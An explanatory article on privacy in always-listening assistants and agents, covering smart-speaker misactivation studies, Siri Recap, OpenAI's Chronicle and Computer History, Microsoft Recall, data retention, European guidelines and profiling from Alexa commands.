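Most activations were short. At least half of the HomePod's lasted 4 seconds or more, and a tenth lasted 10 seconds or more. The longest tenth lasted at least 9 seconds on the Home Mini and at least 8 on the second-generation Echo Dot set to "Echo". At the shows' average pace of speech, 10 seconds is about 22 words, enough for a name and a diagnosis. A few activations lasted up to 43 seconds, but each of these happened only once.

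The researchers replayed the passages that had woken the speakers ten more times (twice for the Invoke, because of a service outage) to see whether they would wake them again. Most misactivations appeared in less than a quarter of the rounds. Even on the Home Mini, the most consistent speaker, only 20.7% appeared in more than three-quarters. An owner who tries to reproduce a strange activation will usually fail, which makes its cause hard to find. The Echo Dots also woke less often as the researchers repeated the same material, so Amazon may have been adjusting their detectors based on the audio they picked up. The London speakers generally woke less often than those in Boston, and the two sets had very few misactivations in common. The researchers could not tell whether the software or the room caused these differences.

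The study found no evidence of secret wake words. Many triggers sounded like the real phrase. "I'm sorry" could wake Siri, "pickle" could wake a device listening for "Echo", and "lecture on" could wake Cortana. Others did not obviously resemble the wake word, and the researchers could not reproduce them by reading the lines aloud. *Narcos* produced the most misactivations per word, largely during Spanish dialogue. The speakers also failed to respond to many real wake words. "Computer" occurred 60 times in the subtitles but woke a device only 12 times. This may have been the correct behavior, since no character was addressing an Echo, and the researchers suspected that the makers had tried to filter out wake words spoken out of context.

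### What accidental triggers have in common

Schönherr and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Germany, with eleven speakers from eight manufacturers and a stricter test. They played 24-hour samples of five US television shows, four news programmes and four collections of recorded speech, each twice. Light sensors on the speakers detected activations. The researchers replayed a ten-second snippet around each suspected trigger ten times to confirm it. Two reviewers then excluded any trigger caused by the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa", which Dubois and colleagues would have counted.

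In those 312 hours of audio, "Cortana" had 197 accidental triggers, "Alexa" 99, "Computer" 77, "Amazon" 57 and "Echo" 43. The Google speaker had 16 and the HomePod 8. The two studies had similar results for Cortana but not for the HomePod, which activated by mistake about fifteen times as often per hour of material in Boston as in Germany. The stricter test explains some of this gap, since it removed activations that never happened again, but probably not all of it. Different shows and software versions may account for the rest. The gap is a good reason not to treat any single rate as a fixed property of a product.

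The makers' servers also accepted about half of the accidental triggers, depending on the wake word, though Microsoft's accepted only 8 of Cortana's 197. Even when Amazon's server rejected an activation, the Echo had already uploaded one or two seconds of sound, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. If the server accepted it, the upload could easily reach ten seconds or more.

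The researchers also looked for a way to predict which words would wake a speaker. They compared words as sequences of phones, the individual sounds of speech, and measured how much one sequence would have to change to become another:

L = (s·S + d·D + i·I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of phones substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the total number of phones. The factors s, d and i give some kinds of change more weight than others. A more advanced version also gave each phone its own weight, so that swapping one vowel for another could add less to the distance than swapping a vowel for a consonant. With the best-fitting factors, an extra sound added much less than a missing one, so a phrase could contain some unrelated sounds and still wake the device as long as most of the wake word was there, as in "all acts of" for "Alexa". Among 50,000 English words ranked by this distance from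 "Computer", 32 of the nearest 100 woke the speaker. The same method would help someone who wanted to wake a speaker on purpose.

On this evidence, a good wake word sounds unlike everyday speech. Longer wake words help, and the researchers recommend two-word phrases, but "Echo" had fewer triggers than "Hey Cortana" in their word tests. The language spoken also matters. Echo devices often mistook the Mandarin *dàgē* ("big brother") for "Echo", and in German weather forecasts "Am Sonntag" ("on Sunday") could pass for "Amazon".

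Neither study would count it as a misactivation when someone says the wake word without meaning to address the speaker. Over 96 hours of news programmes, the speaker listening for "Amazon" had 12 accidental triggers, but newsreaders also woke it 62 times by saying the word itself. Of those, 49 referred to the company and 13 to the rainforest, which was on fire at the time. An owner would hardly care about the difference between the two kinds of activation. Counting both, the rate of unwanted activations was about six times the rate of misactivations.

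No comparable count seems to exist for assistants released between 2024 and 2026, so the 2020 figures are a baseline for an older generation of detectors. In 2026, Saraswat and colleagues described false activations as a persistent challenge, but their data include no rate per hour or per word.

### Listening on without the wake word

Makers of voice assistants have been removing the need to repeat the wake word. According to Google's *Make chats more natural and efficient with Continued Conversation*, a speaker running Gemini, the successor to Google Assistant, can keep its microphone active for a few seconds after answering, while its lights pulse. Once an owner turns this on, it works for everyone in the house, including guests. In Gemini's longer "live" conversations, people have up to about 15 seconds to follow up. Amazon's *How Follow Up Mode Works on Alexa+* describes a similar setting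 for the newer version of Alexa. On some Echo devices with screens, a person facing the screen can also interrupt Alexa without the wake word.

A follow-up window makes misactivation harder to define. A misactivation is an activation without the wake word, but inside the window no wake word is necessary. If a smart speaker answers a remark that one guest made to another, the mistake would not appear in a count like those of 2020. Such mistakes could still matter more than misactivations, because the microphone may be open for longer. Suppose a household gets 20 answers a day and the microphone stays open for 15 seconds after each. That comes to five minutes of open microphone, compared with half a minute for three misactivations of ten seconds. The window is less of a problem in one respect, since somebody has just been talking to the device and its lights show that it is listening. It seems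 most sensible to treat the window as an extension of the original call, lasting a stated number of seconds, and to count an answer to speech not meant for the device as an error in its own right.

Google handles commands more cautiously during live conversations. A person can keep talking without repeating "Hey Google," but must say it again for an action in the house, such as switching on a lamp. The smart speaker then leaves the conversation to carry out the command.

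Some developers want to remove the wake word and have the device infer when somebody is addressing it. Kim and colleagues at Attention Labs built a system that makes this decision before any transcription. It sorts speech into remarks to a person and remarks to the device, and forwards a remark only if its confidence is high enough. Their examples of hard cases include "turn that on" and "do it again", which use the same words whether the speaker is addressing a person or a machine. The system therefore considers the direction and tone of the voice, and then the recent conversation. Tone is useful because people tend to speak more loudly, slowly and deliberately to machines.

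On 60 hours of English conversation with several speakers, the system had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.83 using sound alone. Adding a camera raised these to 0.97 and 0.93. In a household that makes 30 real requests a day, the audio-only system would respond to about 25, miss about five, and also respond to about three remarks that were not for it. Precision depends on how much other talk there is, so a talkative household would get more false responses than a quiet one. The company tested the system on its own data, chosen to include many ambiguous exchanges. Even so, the audio-only result is poor compared with the precision above 99% that Kim and colleagues report for wake words under controlled conditions.

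Without a wake word, people also lose a rule they could follow to avoid calling the agent. They can avoid saying "Alexa", but can hardly avoid speaking in a tone that a classifier associates with machines. An agent that infers it is being addressed is still detecting a call, even if unreliably, whereas one that acts because it infers someone would like help is acting without a call.

### Calls that reach back in time

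A call can apply to speech that came before it. An Echo's upload includes about half a second of sound from before the wake word, which is about one word at the pace of the television shows. Live Rewind on the Apple Watch goes back 15 seconds, or about 33 words at the same pace, enough for two or three sentences.

The case for treating this as an ordinary call is that the user asked for those particular words. Someone who missed the name of a restaurant wants the last 15 seconds and could not have asked for them earlier. Apple also makes the text disappear about 30 seconds after the screen dims, unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it. The watch chimes when the wearer double-presses the crown, even on silent, so that people nearby know.

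Live Rewind's chime, though, sounds only after people have said the words that the watch is turning into text, whereas people near a smart speaker can hear someone say "Alexa" and choose their next words accordingly. If a device that captures sound from before it wakes is triggered by mistake, it takes that earlier sound too.

A maker should state both the moment of a call and its reach, meaning the stretch of sound the call lets the agent use. The reach can't be longer than the device's memory, so a longer reach requires holding more sound during standby. To understand "What's the weather, Alexa?", with the name at the end, a smart speaker would have to hold the whole question. A device with a reach of a day would have to keep a day of everyone's talk in case its owner asked for it, which would make it little different from a recorder.

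It is more useful to ask what would have happened without the call. Apple says Live Rewind transcribes nothing until the wearer presses the crown, so the watch can reasonably be described as in standby until then. The same is not true of a notetaker that has already transcribed the conversation and only displays the transcript on request.

### A schedule set once

Apple gives "only at work" and "never at night" as examples of schedules for Siri Recap. The wearer sets the schedule once, perhaps months before a given conversation, so each morning's scheduled start could count as the wearer calling on the agent or as use of a standing permission.

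People treat many other schedules as calls. An alarm clock that rings at seven is doing what its owner asked, even if the owner set it a year ago and has forgotten. A watch that starts taking notes at nine is arguably doing the same. Requiring a button press every morning would not obviously be better, because people press buttons out of habit.

But the owner of an alarm clock knows exactly what it will do, while someone who chooses "only at work" in March cannot know who will come to their desk in October with bad news. That one choice also covers 2,080 hours a year, assuming eight hours a day, five days a week. An earlier Amazon feature let people talk to Alexa without repeating the wake word, but they had to ask for the mode each time, and it ended by itself if no request came within a short period, according to Amazon's *Conversation Mode helps interactions with Alexa feel more natural*.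 Covering the same working year that way would take at least 260 requests, one for each workday.

The wording of a schedule matters too. "Only at work" specifies when the watch should run, while "never at night" only rules out some hours, so it reads much more like a limit on a general permission. A schedule based on place is also looser than one based on time, because a wearer may go to the office on a Saturday to collect a coat.

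A schedule can reasonably count as calling on the agent, but only for the task it names and during the hours it names. A wearer who sets Siri Recap to "only at work" has asked for summaries at work, including summaries of meetings. If the watch heard the wearer promise a colleague some figures, that setting would not be a request to draft the email. The schedule also can't replace the colleague's agreement, because the colleague had no part in setting it.

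Even this limited call weakens over time, because a wearer who has forgotten a schedule is no longer really asking for anything. The watch's notice at the start of each session helps, but one that appears 260 times a year is easy to ignore. If a schedule lapsed after a month unless the wearer renewed it, it would be closer to a real request, but the feature would stop working for anyone who forgot to renew.

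## What an idle agent may keep

A watch that takes notes for 2,080 hours a year is much less worrying if nothing is kept at the end of each day. Makers mostly respond to this concern by saying what they delete, usually the audio or the screenshots, which leaves open what else is kept and on whose machine.

Agents keep data in four ways. The briefest is the buffer, which holds a few seconds of sound and loses them when the power goes off. Temporary files are raw captures that a program writes to disk and deletes on a timer. Until then, other software on the machine, including backup tools and malware, may be able to copy them. Derived data, such as transcripts and summaries, outlast the raw material and often have no expiry date. Server copies can be raw or derived and can last a second or ten years. The maker always holds them, so the agent's owner depends on the maker's rules, staff and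 lawyers.

### How Siri Recap turns sound into notes

Siri Recap first runs a small model on the watch's S11 chip that checks only whether people are talking nearby, without transcribing them, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch's new Audio Intelligence features work*, which quotes a privacy paper Apple published with the watch. If the model detects a conversation, the watch buffers the sound in the Secure Exclave, a part of the chip that the operating system, apps, the wearer and Apple cannot read.

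The watch then encrypts the sound and sends it to the matching compartment on the wearer's iPhone. Software there decrypts the sound, transcribes it and condenses the transcript to less than half its length. Apple says this step removes filler words, repetition and anything that suggests the tone of the conversation, but keeps the topics. Both devices delete the sound as soon as they have processed it.

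The iPhone sends the condensed text to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple built so that its own staff cannot see the data being processed. Fortuna, in *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day*, lists the context sent with the text: what was playing on the device, calendar entries, and rough place labels such as "home" or "grocery store", but no exact coordinates. The servers write the summary, return it and, according to Apple, keep nothing. Outsiders can't observe the deletion, so a wearer relies on Apple's word and on the inspections Apple allows.

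Even at "less than half", the condensed version of an hour's talk could run to nearly 4,000 words, or eight pages, at the pace of the television dialogue used for the storage estimates. The wearer sees only a short summary, but Apple's servers may briefly hold this much fuller version. Privacy Guides' *New "Siri Recap" Feature for Apple Watches Can Create Summaries* (2026) notes that the servers have to decrypt the text to summarise it, which makes the design less secure than one that does all its work on the device. Apple says that Siri Recap "doesn't produce a transcript". The wearer doesn't receive one, but the iPhone does make a full transcript inside the exclave as an intermediate step.

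The summaries go into the Siri app on the wearer's devices, and Apple says it cannot read the copies that sync between them. Apple is less clear about how long they last. It says recaps "can be set" to delete themselves after up to seven days, but the heading above that statement promises deletion if the wearer takes no action. Fortuna, working from the privacy paper, describes the seven-day expiry as automatic. Either way, the wearer can save a summary indefinitely or export it to another app such as Notes, where the expiry presumably doesn't apply.

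The watch's other audio features keep less. Live Rewind sends a snippet to Private Cloud Compute only if the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it. For Music Recognition, if the watch has detected a song and the wearer opens the Smart Stack, the watch's column of widgets, the chip computes a compact signature of the music and sends only that to Shazam, Apple's song-identification service. Apple says nobody can turn the signature back into sound. Derived data like this can be harmless because it does little more than identify a song, whereas a summary of a conversation is useful because it tells a reader what people talked about.

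### From Chronicle's screenshots to a log of clicks and typing

OpenAI's Chronicle saved screenshots as temporary files and deleted them after six hours, but OpenAI specified that the deletion happened while Chronicle was running. If a user quit Chronicle at noon, the morning's screenshots might therefore have stayed on disk until it ran again or the operating system cleared the folder. OpenAI promised not to train its models on screenshots processed on its servers, and not to store them afterwards unless the law required it.

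That exception matters in practice. In 2025, during a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. A court order can override a company's promise to delete the sound or images it receives, but it can't make the company produce any that it never received.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's Codex for Mac now watches your screen to build context* noted that Chronicle stored its memories as plain text files, which stayed on the user's machine indefinitely. Once Codex had drawn on a memory in a later session, its contents could leave the machine, and OpenAI could use them to improve its models if the user's settings allowed.

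OpenAI has since replaced Chronicle with Computer History, an optional feature of the ChatGPT app for Mac that launched on 13 August 2026 (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Business*, 2026). According to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle*, it uses macOS accessibility tools to log clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps. It takes no screenshots and keeps these events for up to 48 hours, eight times as long as Chronicle kept screenshots. OpenAI processes the events on its servers to write memories, which, as with Chronicle, stay on the Mac as plain text until the user deletes them.

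Losing the screenshots is an improvement in some respects. Kaspersky's *Dear diary* says that Computer History can read a video's title but not see the picture, and that it logs only the window title of a video call unless live captions are on. It skips password fields that show dots. But it reads text as the user types, so it could presumably log a message the user wrote but decided not to send. Kaspersky, which sells security software, cites tests in which two hours of ordinary use produced about 3,500 events. At that rate, two eight-hour working days would produce about 28,000. The number on disk at any one time is probably lower, because Kaspersky says the app deletes the events behind each summary after writing the summary.

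The raw events are somewhat safer than Chronicle's screenshots were, because they sit in a part of the disk reserved for the ChatGPT app, which other programs can open only with the user's permission. The summaries lack this protection, and any program running under the same user account may be able to read them, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT's new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity*. Infostealers are malware that searches a computer for data worth stealing, and a text file describing the owner's week in order would make that search much easier.

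Plain text does let the owner open the file, see exactly what the agent has kept, and correct or remove it without depending on the maker's viewer. Encryption would make the notes harder to steal but also harder to inspect. Theft seems the greater risk, since few users will ever open the folder, and a viewer in the app could show them the same notes, as Computer History's already does.

Kaspersky says that when the assistant uses a summary in a conversation, OpenAI also stores that summary on its servers, under the same rules as any other chat. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* reports that OpenAI does not train on the memory files, but may train on chats that include them, depending on the user's settings.

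### How Microsoft rebuilt Recall

Microsoft had faced the same problem in May 2024, when it announced Recall, a feature of new Windows computers that would take a screenshot every few seconds and let the owner search them later. Recall processed and stored the screenshots on the computer, so Microsoft could say that it saw none of them. InternetUA's *ChatGPT запам'ятає вашу роботу на Mac* (2026) reports that Microsoft originally planned to switch Recall on by default.

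Security researchers who tried early versions found that Recall stored the text from its screenshots in an unencrypted database file. Any program running under the owner's account could copy it, and one researcher published a short tool that did so. Microsoft postponed the launch and rebuilt the feature. The new version was off by default, encrypted its database and required the owner to verify their identity through Windows Hello with a face, fingerprint or PIN. Microsoft released it in April 2025.

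The Next Web reports that a researcher showed in early 2026 how Recall's encrypted database could still be exploited after the rebuild. Encryption protects the database only while it is locked, and Recall must unlock it whenever the owner searches, so malware already on the machine can wait for that moment.

Recall keeps raw screenshots for a long time and sends nothing to Microsoft, while Chronicle discarded its screenshots within hours but first sent some to OpenAI. Recall suits an owner who distrusts the maker, and Chronicle was arguably better for someone more worried about a thief finding months of screenshots. But Chronicle lost much of that advantage by leaving its summaries unprotected. Kaspersky thinks Recall's bad publicity led OpenAI to drop screenshots from Computer History. If so, OpenAI responded to only part of the early criticism of Recall, which was mostly about storing data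 in a readable file.

### Copies on a maker's server

Smart speakers keep little in standby, but their makers may save what they record after waking. Owners of a few Echo models in the United States could once choose a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the speaker turn requests into text itself and send Amazon only the text. Amazon removed the option on 28 March 2025, saying that its new generative AI features needed the processing power of its servers. Owners can still tell Amazon not to save recordings, and it then deletes the audio after handling each request.

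Amazon's change replaced a limit enforced by the device with a promise to delete recordings. People who wanted their voice to stay at home lost that choice, even if Amazon deletes every recording on time. The change also affects people who wake the speaker by accident. Amazon had already paid a US penalty in 2023 over how long it kept children's Alexa recordings.

Amazon makes a stronger promise about Bee, its wearable notetaker. It says that nobody else, including Amazon, can access a customer's transcripts and summaries unless the customer shares them. But Bee keeps much more than an Echo does. Amazon advertises that Bee can draw on months of conversations, emails and health data to answer questions such as how its wearer tends to respond to stress. Bee needs months of stored text to do this, so a short expiry would defeat the product's purpose.

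The table compares these designs, and includes the standby sound of an Echo and Google's near activations from earlier.

| What the agent holds | Where | For how long | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo: sound in standby | The speaker's temporary memory | A few seconds | The speaker's own software |
| Google: near activations, if the owner turns them on | The device | Up to 63 days | Google's software on the device |
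| Siri Recap: sound | Secure Exclave on watch and iPhone | Until transcribed | Nobody, according to Apple |
| Siri Recap: condensed text | Apple's servers | Until the summary is ready | The summarising software only, according to Apple |
| Siri Recap: summaries | The wearer's devices and iCloud | Up to 7 days with expiry on; longer if saved | The wearer |
| Chronicle: screenshots | A temporary folder; some also went to OpenAI | 6 hours, while running | Other programs on the Mac; OpenAI's servers during processing |
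| Computer History: events | ChatGPT's own storage area; also sent to OpenAI | Up to 48 hours | ChatGPT and programs the user permits; OpenAI's servers during processing |
| Chronicle and Computer History: memories | Text files on the Mac | Until the user deletes them | The user and other programs |
| Recall: screenshots | An encrypted database on the PC | Until the user deletes them or a storage limit is reached | The user, after a Windows Hello check |
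| Bee: transcripts and summaries | The customer's account | Months, or until the customer deletes them | The customer and anyone they share with |

Apart from Recall's screenshots, everything in the table that can last longer than 63 days is text. Makers have become good at deleting sound and images quickly, partly because text contains most of the information a language model uses.

### Apple's claim that no recording exists

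Apple goes further than saying that it stores no audio. It says that nobody could share or hand over a recording from the watch "because no recording exists". Written out as an argument, this is:

1. A recording is stored audio.
2. The watch and the phone delete the audio.
3. So nobody has recorded anything.

The second premise may well be true, and it matters. Fortuna, who extracts evidence from Apple devices for a living, distinguishes a company that chooses not to keep a recording from a design in which nobody ever has one. If Apple's description is accurate, an investigator with a court order, or a thief with a complete copy of the phone's storage, would find no audio to play. Some audio does exist briefly, in buffers that Fast Company Middle East puts at roughly 15 seconds, but nobody can get at it, which is what most people want to know.

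The first premise is the weak one, because ordinary usage supports Dr. Drang's suggestion that making a transcript is a kind of saving. A court's official record of a hearing is usually a transcript. Amazon says in the same announcement that Bee never stores audio and that its green light shows when the device "is recording". Cox, too, describes his chat with the barista as recorded and saved, although his watch kept only a summary.

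Apple could insist on its own definition of "recording", and a dictionary wouldn't settle the matter. A more useful question is what people fear a recording will do. It can let someone who was absent learn what was said, remind someone who was present of things they would have forgotten, prove to a third party that somebody said something, and reproduce a person's voice. A summary does the first two nearly as well as audio, but it is weak proof and cannot reproduce a voice.

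Cox's test shows how much a summary can tell someone who was not listening. While he sat typing in a corner of the café, his watch summarised the barista's chats with other customers, including what some friends did while drunk and the city where somebody's girlfriend's family lived. Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026) reports that during the same test, which Cox ran over Thanksgiving weekend, the watch also picked up a therapy session that his partner had and, from a different room, some of the partner's conversation on the phone.

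Apple compares a recap to "notes you might jot down after a conversation". The comparison fits the summary of Cox's own chat with the barista, which he could have written himself, but not the summaries of other customers' conversations, which he had not consciously heard. Apple says that Siri Recap gives priority to conversations the wearer takes part in, judging by how long and how clearly people speak, but this evidently did not keep the other customers out of Cox's recap.

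### Whether a summary does less harm

Defenders of Apple's design can accept all this and still argue that a summary is much less dangerous than audio, because it loses the speaker's voice, exact words and identity. The loss of the voice is their strongest point. Nobody can play a summary to colleagues, hear in it that the speaker was crying, or use it to imitate the speaker's voice. This protection doesn't depend on how the wearer behaves, because the wearer has no audio to misuse.

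Keeping a summary instead of the exact words protects people less than it seems to. It makes it harder to hold them to a careless phrase, but a summary can be wrong, and then there is no recording to correct it with. According to Bot Mutiny, Cox's partner read the summary of the therapy session and said that it did not accurately reflect what had been said. The Siri app warns that recaps "may omit, misstate, or misinterpret information". Discarding the audio therefore helps someone who did say something embarrassing but can hurt someone wrongly reported to have said it. A saved Live Rewind snippet lacks even this limited protection, since it gives up to 15 seconds of speech word for word.

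Apple does not label speakers in its summaries, though a summary may include names that people said aloud. This could hide who made a remark in a group of ten, but not in a conversation between two people, because the wearer knows who the other person was. Leaving out identity also causes mistakes, because a summary without speakers can be attached to the wrong person. Tangermann (2026), in *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation*, relays a test by Victoria Song of The Verge, whose watch summarised TikTok videos she was watching as if they were part of her life.

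Apple also filters its recaps, which it says are designed to leave out hateful language, financial data, government identity numbers and other material, though it warns that the filter may miss some of this. Its examples don't include health information, and the therapy session suggests the filter does not reliably exclude it. Recognising that a conversation is private is harder than filtering out a card number, because it depends on who is talking and why.

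So the reply is partly right. If a maker must keep something, a short summary that expires within a week is better for the people it describes than a year of audio. But the summary is still a record, so deleting the audio doesn't mean that nobody has recorded anything. Apple seems to recognise this elsewhere, in its *Myna Third-Party Participant Notice*, which covers a tool that its employees use to summarise meetings. Under the words "No Recordings", Apple explains that Myna creates no permanent audio files, but that the employee's device keeps a summary made from a transcript with the speakers' names. Apple evidently thinks that outsiders in those meetings should know about the summary.

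### What the European guidelines hold

European data protection law covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identifiable person, which can include text as well as sound. In its 2021 guidelines on voice assistants, the European Data Protection Board therefore treats transcripts and system logs as personal data, along with voice recordings. Under that approach, keeping a transcript or summary after the audio is deleted still requires its own justification.

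In its guidelines, the Board asks the maker to set a retention period for each kind of data and each purpose, and to keep nothing longer than the purpose needs. It criticises assistants that keep personal data until the user asks for deletion, which it considers incompatible with the law's limit on storage. OpenAI's memory files and Bee's transcripts last until the user deletes them. A recap that expires after seven days comes much closer to the Board's standard, if the expiry really is the default.

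This is hard to apply to OpenAI's files because the Board was writing about voice assistants whose makers held the data. The memory files sit on the user's own computer, and the law exempts people who handle data for purely personal purposes. That exemption does not cover OpenAI's processing of the events on its servers. The matter became practical on 20 August 2026, when OpenAI opened Computer History to business customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, a week after launching it elsewhere. Those businesses cannot easily claim that a log of office work is personal. Apple has held Siri Recap back from the EU for now.

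The Board also says that if a provider learns its assistant has taken in data by accident, it should check whether it has a legal basis for each use, and otherwise delete the data. For a speaker, this means deleting the recording of a misactivation and anything derived from it. The rule is harder to apply to a notetaker, which needs no wake word, so the lack of one doesn't show that it picked up the conversation at the next table by mistake. Apple says that the feature should focus on the wearer's own conversations, so it could treat a summary of the next table's conversation as an error to delete. But Apple has designed the system so that it can't read the summaries, and it would not learn of the error unless the wearer reported it.

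The guidelines also warn that voice recordings are especially hard to anonymise, because people can be identified by what they say as well as by how they sound. Removing the voice and the speaker labels therefore does not make a summary anonymous. The customer in Cox's café whose girlfriend's family lives in a particular city would probably recognise himself in the summary, and any friend who read it might recognise him too.

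## What an idle agent may infer

A rule about what an agent may keep doesn't limit what it may infer from a sound or a screenshot before deleting it. A device could delete each second of audio almost immediately and still conclude that somebody in the house is ill. Makers therefore have to decide separately what an agent may infer on standby.

### Four levels of inference

The simplest kind of inference detects an event, such as a siren, a breaking window or a cough. The next recognises content, meaning what somebody said or what a document on the screen contains. An agent can also identify a person, for instance by telling household members apart by voice. The last kind is profiling, or drawing conclusions about what someone is like or wants, such as that she is short of money or looking for a new job.

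Harm doesn't rise steadily from one level to the next, partly because software can skip levels. *Panoptispy* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2018) describes software from an advertising company, Silverpush, that used phone microphones to pick up ultrasonic beacons, signals too high for people to hear, and so identify what the phone's owner was watching on television. Another team found 234 apps in Google's store that listened for such beacons constantly. These apps produced a profile by detecting the beacons alone, and could ignore everything said in the room. *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues, 2022) points out that the sound of a voice can reveal age, health or mood, so an agent could also profile a speaker without transcribing anything.

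### Why deleting the sound is not enough

A label such as "arguing, 19:42" takes about 15 bytes. An agent that wrote ten of these a day for ten years would fill about 550 kB, the same space as 17 seconds of raw sound. Someone reading the labels could still tell which evenings a couple fought and whether the fights were becoming more frequent.

Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, built a desktop agent called Coco. Every few seconds, a model looks at recent screenshots and writes a short note on what the user has been doing, a guess at the user's immediate goal, and a judgement on whether help would be welcome. Coco's long-term memory consists of these notes and more general statements about the user, which the same model periodically derives from the notes. The model can run on a single powerful personal computer, so the raw screen content never has to leave the user's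 machine. A ban on sending screenshots, or on keeping them for long, would hardly constrain Coco.

A limit on storage restricts some inferences if it also covers derived data. A device can recognise a voice only by comparing it with something saved earlier, and a profile builds up over days or weeks. Amazon's Voice ID, which tells household members apart, stops working if the owner chooses not to save recordings, according to Washington University in St. Louis, where Iqbal works.

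### One conversation, three uses

Suppose an agent in standby hears a woman tell her husband that she has been getting out of breath on the stairs and plans to call the doctor on Monday. The agent could remind her on Monday to call, show her an advertisement for a heart-rate monitor, or adjust a score that an insurer uses to set her premium. A rule about recording would treat all three alike, because the microphone picks up the same words each time.

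The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which bases privacy on the norms of the setting that information came from, distinguishes between them. Applying it means asking whom the information is about, who passes it on, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared, such as in confidence or for sale. Changing any one of these can make an acceptable flow of information wrong. For example, it is appropriate for a patient to tell a doctor about symptoms, but not for the doctor to tell the patient's employer.

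The reminder gives the woman information about herself, to help her do something she said she meant to do. Few people would object, provided the agent doesn't announce it in front of guests. The reminder is the least objectionable of the three uses, but it depends most on the agent knowing which of the two people at breakfast was speaking.

The advertisement gives a company something she said to her husband, for commercial use. She was not addressing the company, as people do when they type a search, so their acceptance of advertisements based on their searches does not show that this one is acceptable. The advertisement might also reveal her worry to someone else, such as a daughter who uses the same tablet.

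The insurer is a hard case because insurers often ask about symptoms and applicants may have to answer truthfully, so both the recipient and the kind of information can be normal. The problem with listening is the terms, since an applicant who fills in a form knows that she is being asked and can explain that she has just had a bad cold. If the insurer's software could raise a premium because of a cough, as in the earlier example, it wouldn't need her words, so the most harmful use might need only the lowest level of inference.

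### Profiles from deliberate commands

Most people who suspect a device of eavesdropping do so because an advertisement matched something they had said. Sometimes they had said it to the device on purpose. WashU gives the example of someone who asks Alexa to play a Rolling Stones song and later sees an advertisement for a Rolling Stones poster.

Iqbal and colleagues tested whether such commands affect advertising. They invented ten users and gave each one an Echo, an Amazon account and a separate internet address. Nine users each had an interest, such as fashion or dating, and the tenth was a control. For each of the nine, the researchers installed the 50 most-reviewed Alexa skills in the matching category. Software then spoke the sample commands that the skills' developers suggest. Afterwards, the researchers used a browser logged in to each account to visit popular websites that auction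 their advertising space automatically and make the bids visible in the browser. Advertisers tend to bid more for a visitor they know something about, so higher bids suggest that they have received information about the user.

Installing the skills made no clear difference in bids, but speaking to them did. The table compares each user's bids with the control's over 25 rounds of visits. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the commands had no effect, adjusted for the researchers' nine comparisons.

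| Interest | Median bid, relative to control | Mean bid, relative to control | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets & Animals | 5.2× | 1.5× | 0.030 |
| Religion & Spirituality | 4.0× | 2.1× | 0.030 |
| Connected Car | 3.3× | 1.7× | 0.026 |
| Dating | 3.3× | 1.3× | 0.030 |
| Navigation & Trip Planners | 3.3× | 1.7× | 0.015 |
| Fashion & Style | 3.0× | 2.6× | 0.040 |
| Smart Home | 2.4× | 1.4× | 0.225 |
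| Wine & Beverages | 2.2× | 2.0× | 0.225 |
| Health & Fitness | 1.9× | 2.0× | 0.225 |

Six of the nine differences are statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The study's best-known figure, bids as much as 30 times higher, is less well supported. It compares the highest bids for the health user with the control's average, and the health user's bids as a whole did not differ significantly from the control's. The study also had only one control account, so a quirk in it could have made bids for all nine others look high. The lack of any clear difference before the commands makes this less likely.

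The researchers also asked Amazon for the data it held on each user. Amazon returned advertising interests for only three of them, and some were crude. It listed the fashion user under fashion and beauty, but the health user under "DIY & Tools". Amazon's own advertisements sometimes matched better. It advertised a dehumidifier seven times to the health user, who had tried an air-quality skill. Amazon's policies did not clearly mention this use of Alexa data until after the researchers published a draft of their findings.

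The software addressed the Echo every time, so none of this involved standby. The researchers studied the records of which skills people install and use, and they note that Amazon did not directly use voice recordings to target advertisements at the time, although it had patented the idea. A household can therefore be profiled through its Echo even if the microphone never picks up a word by mistake.

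### The search for covert recording

Pan and colleagues looked for secret recording in 17,260 Android apps from Google's store and three Chinese app stores. About 44% of the apps asked for permission to use the microphone. The researchers examined the code of all 17,260 apps and ran 9,100 of them on test devices, where a program pressed the buttons. They captured and decrypted the apps' internet traffic and searched it for images, sound and video.

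They found 21 cases of an app sending out such media, and judged 12 to be leaks because users would not expect the transfer or the app sent it unencrypted. None of the 21 was a sound recording. TechTarget reported the result as good news because it meant phones most likely are not secretly listening.

Some apps were recording the screen, though. GoPuff, a delivery app, began filming users' activity in the app as soon as they opened it and sent the video to Appsee, an analytics company. The video could include the postcode a user typed. Android required no permission for this, and the app gave no notice. Appsee let developers hide sensitive fields, but only five of the 33 apps that included its software did so. GoPuff removed the software after the researchers reported it. An app for a hotel-industry conference sent out 45 screenshots, one showing a message to another attendee.

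The method left out what apps do in the background, and it would have missed sound that an app had turned into text. Two voice assistants in the study, Hound and Robin, transcribed speech on the phone and uploaded only the words. The researchers also checked unusually large uploads by hand, but they set the cut-off at 100 kB, and an hour of television dialogue takes only about 47 kB as text. The study is good evidence that popular apps of the time were not uploading audio wholesale, but much weaker evidence about an app that transcribes quietly in the background, which is easier to build now than it was in 2018.

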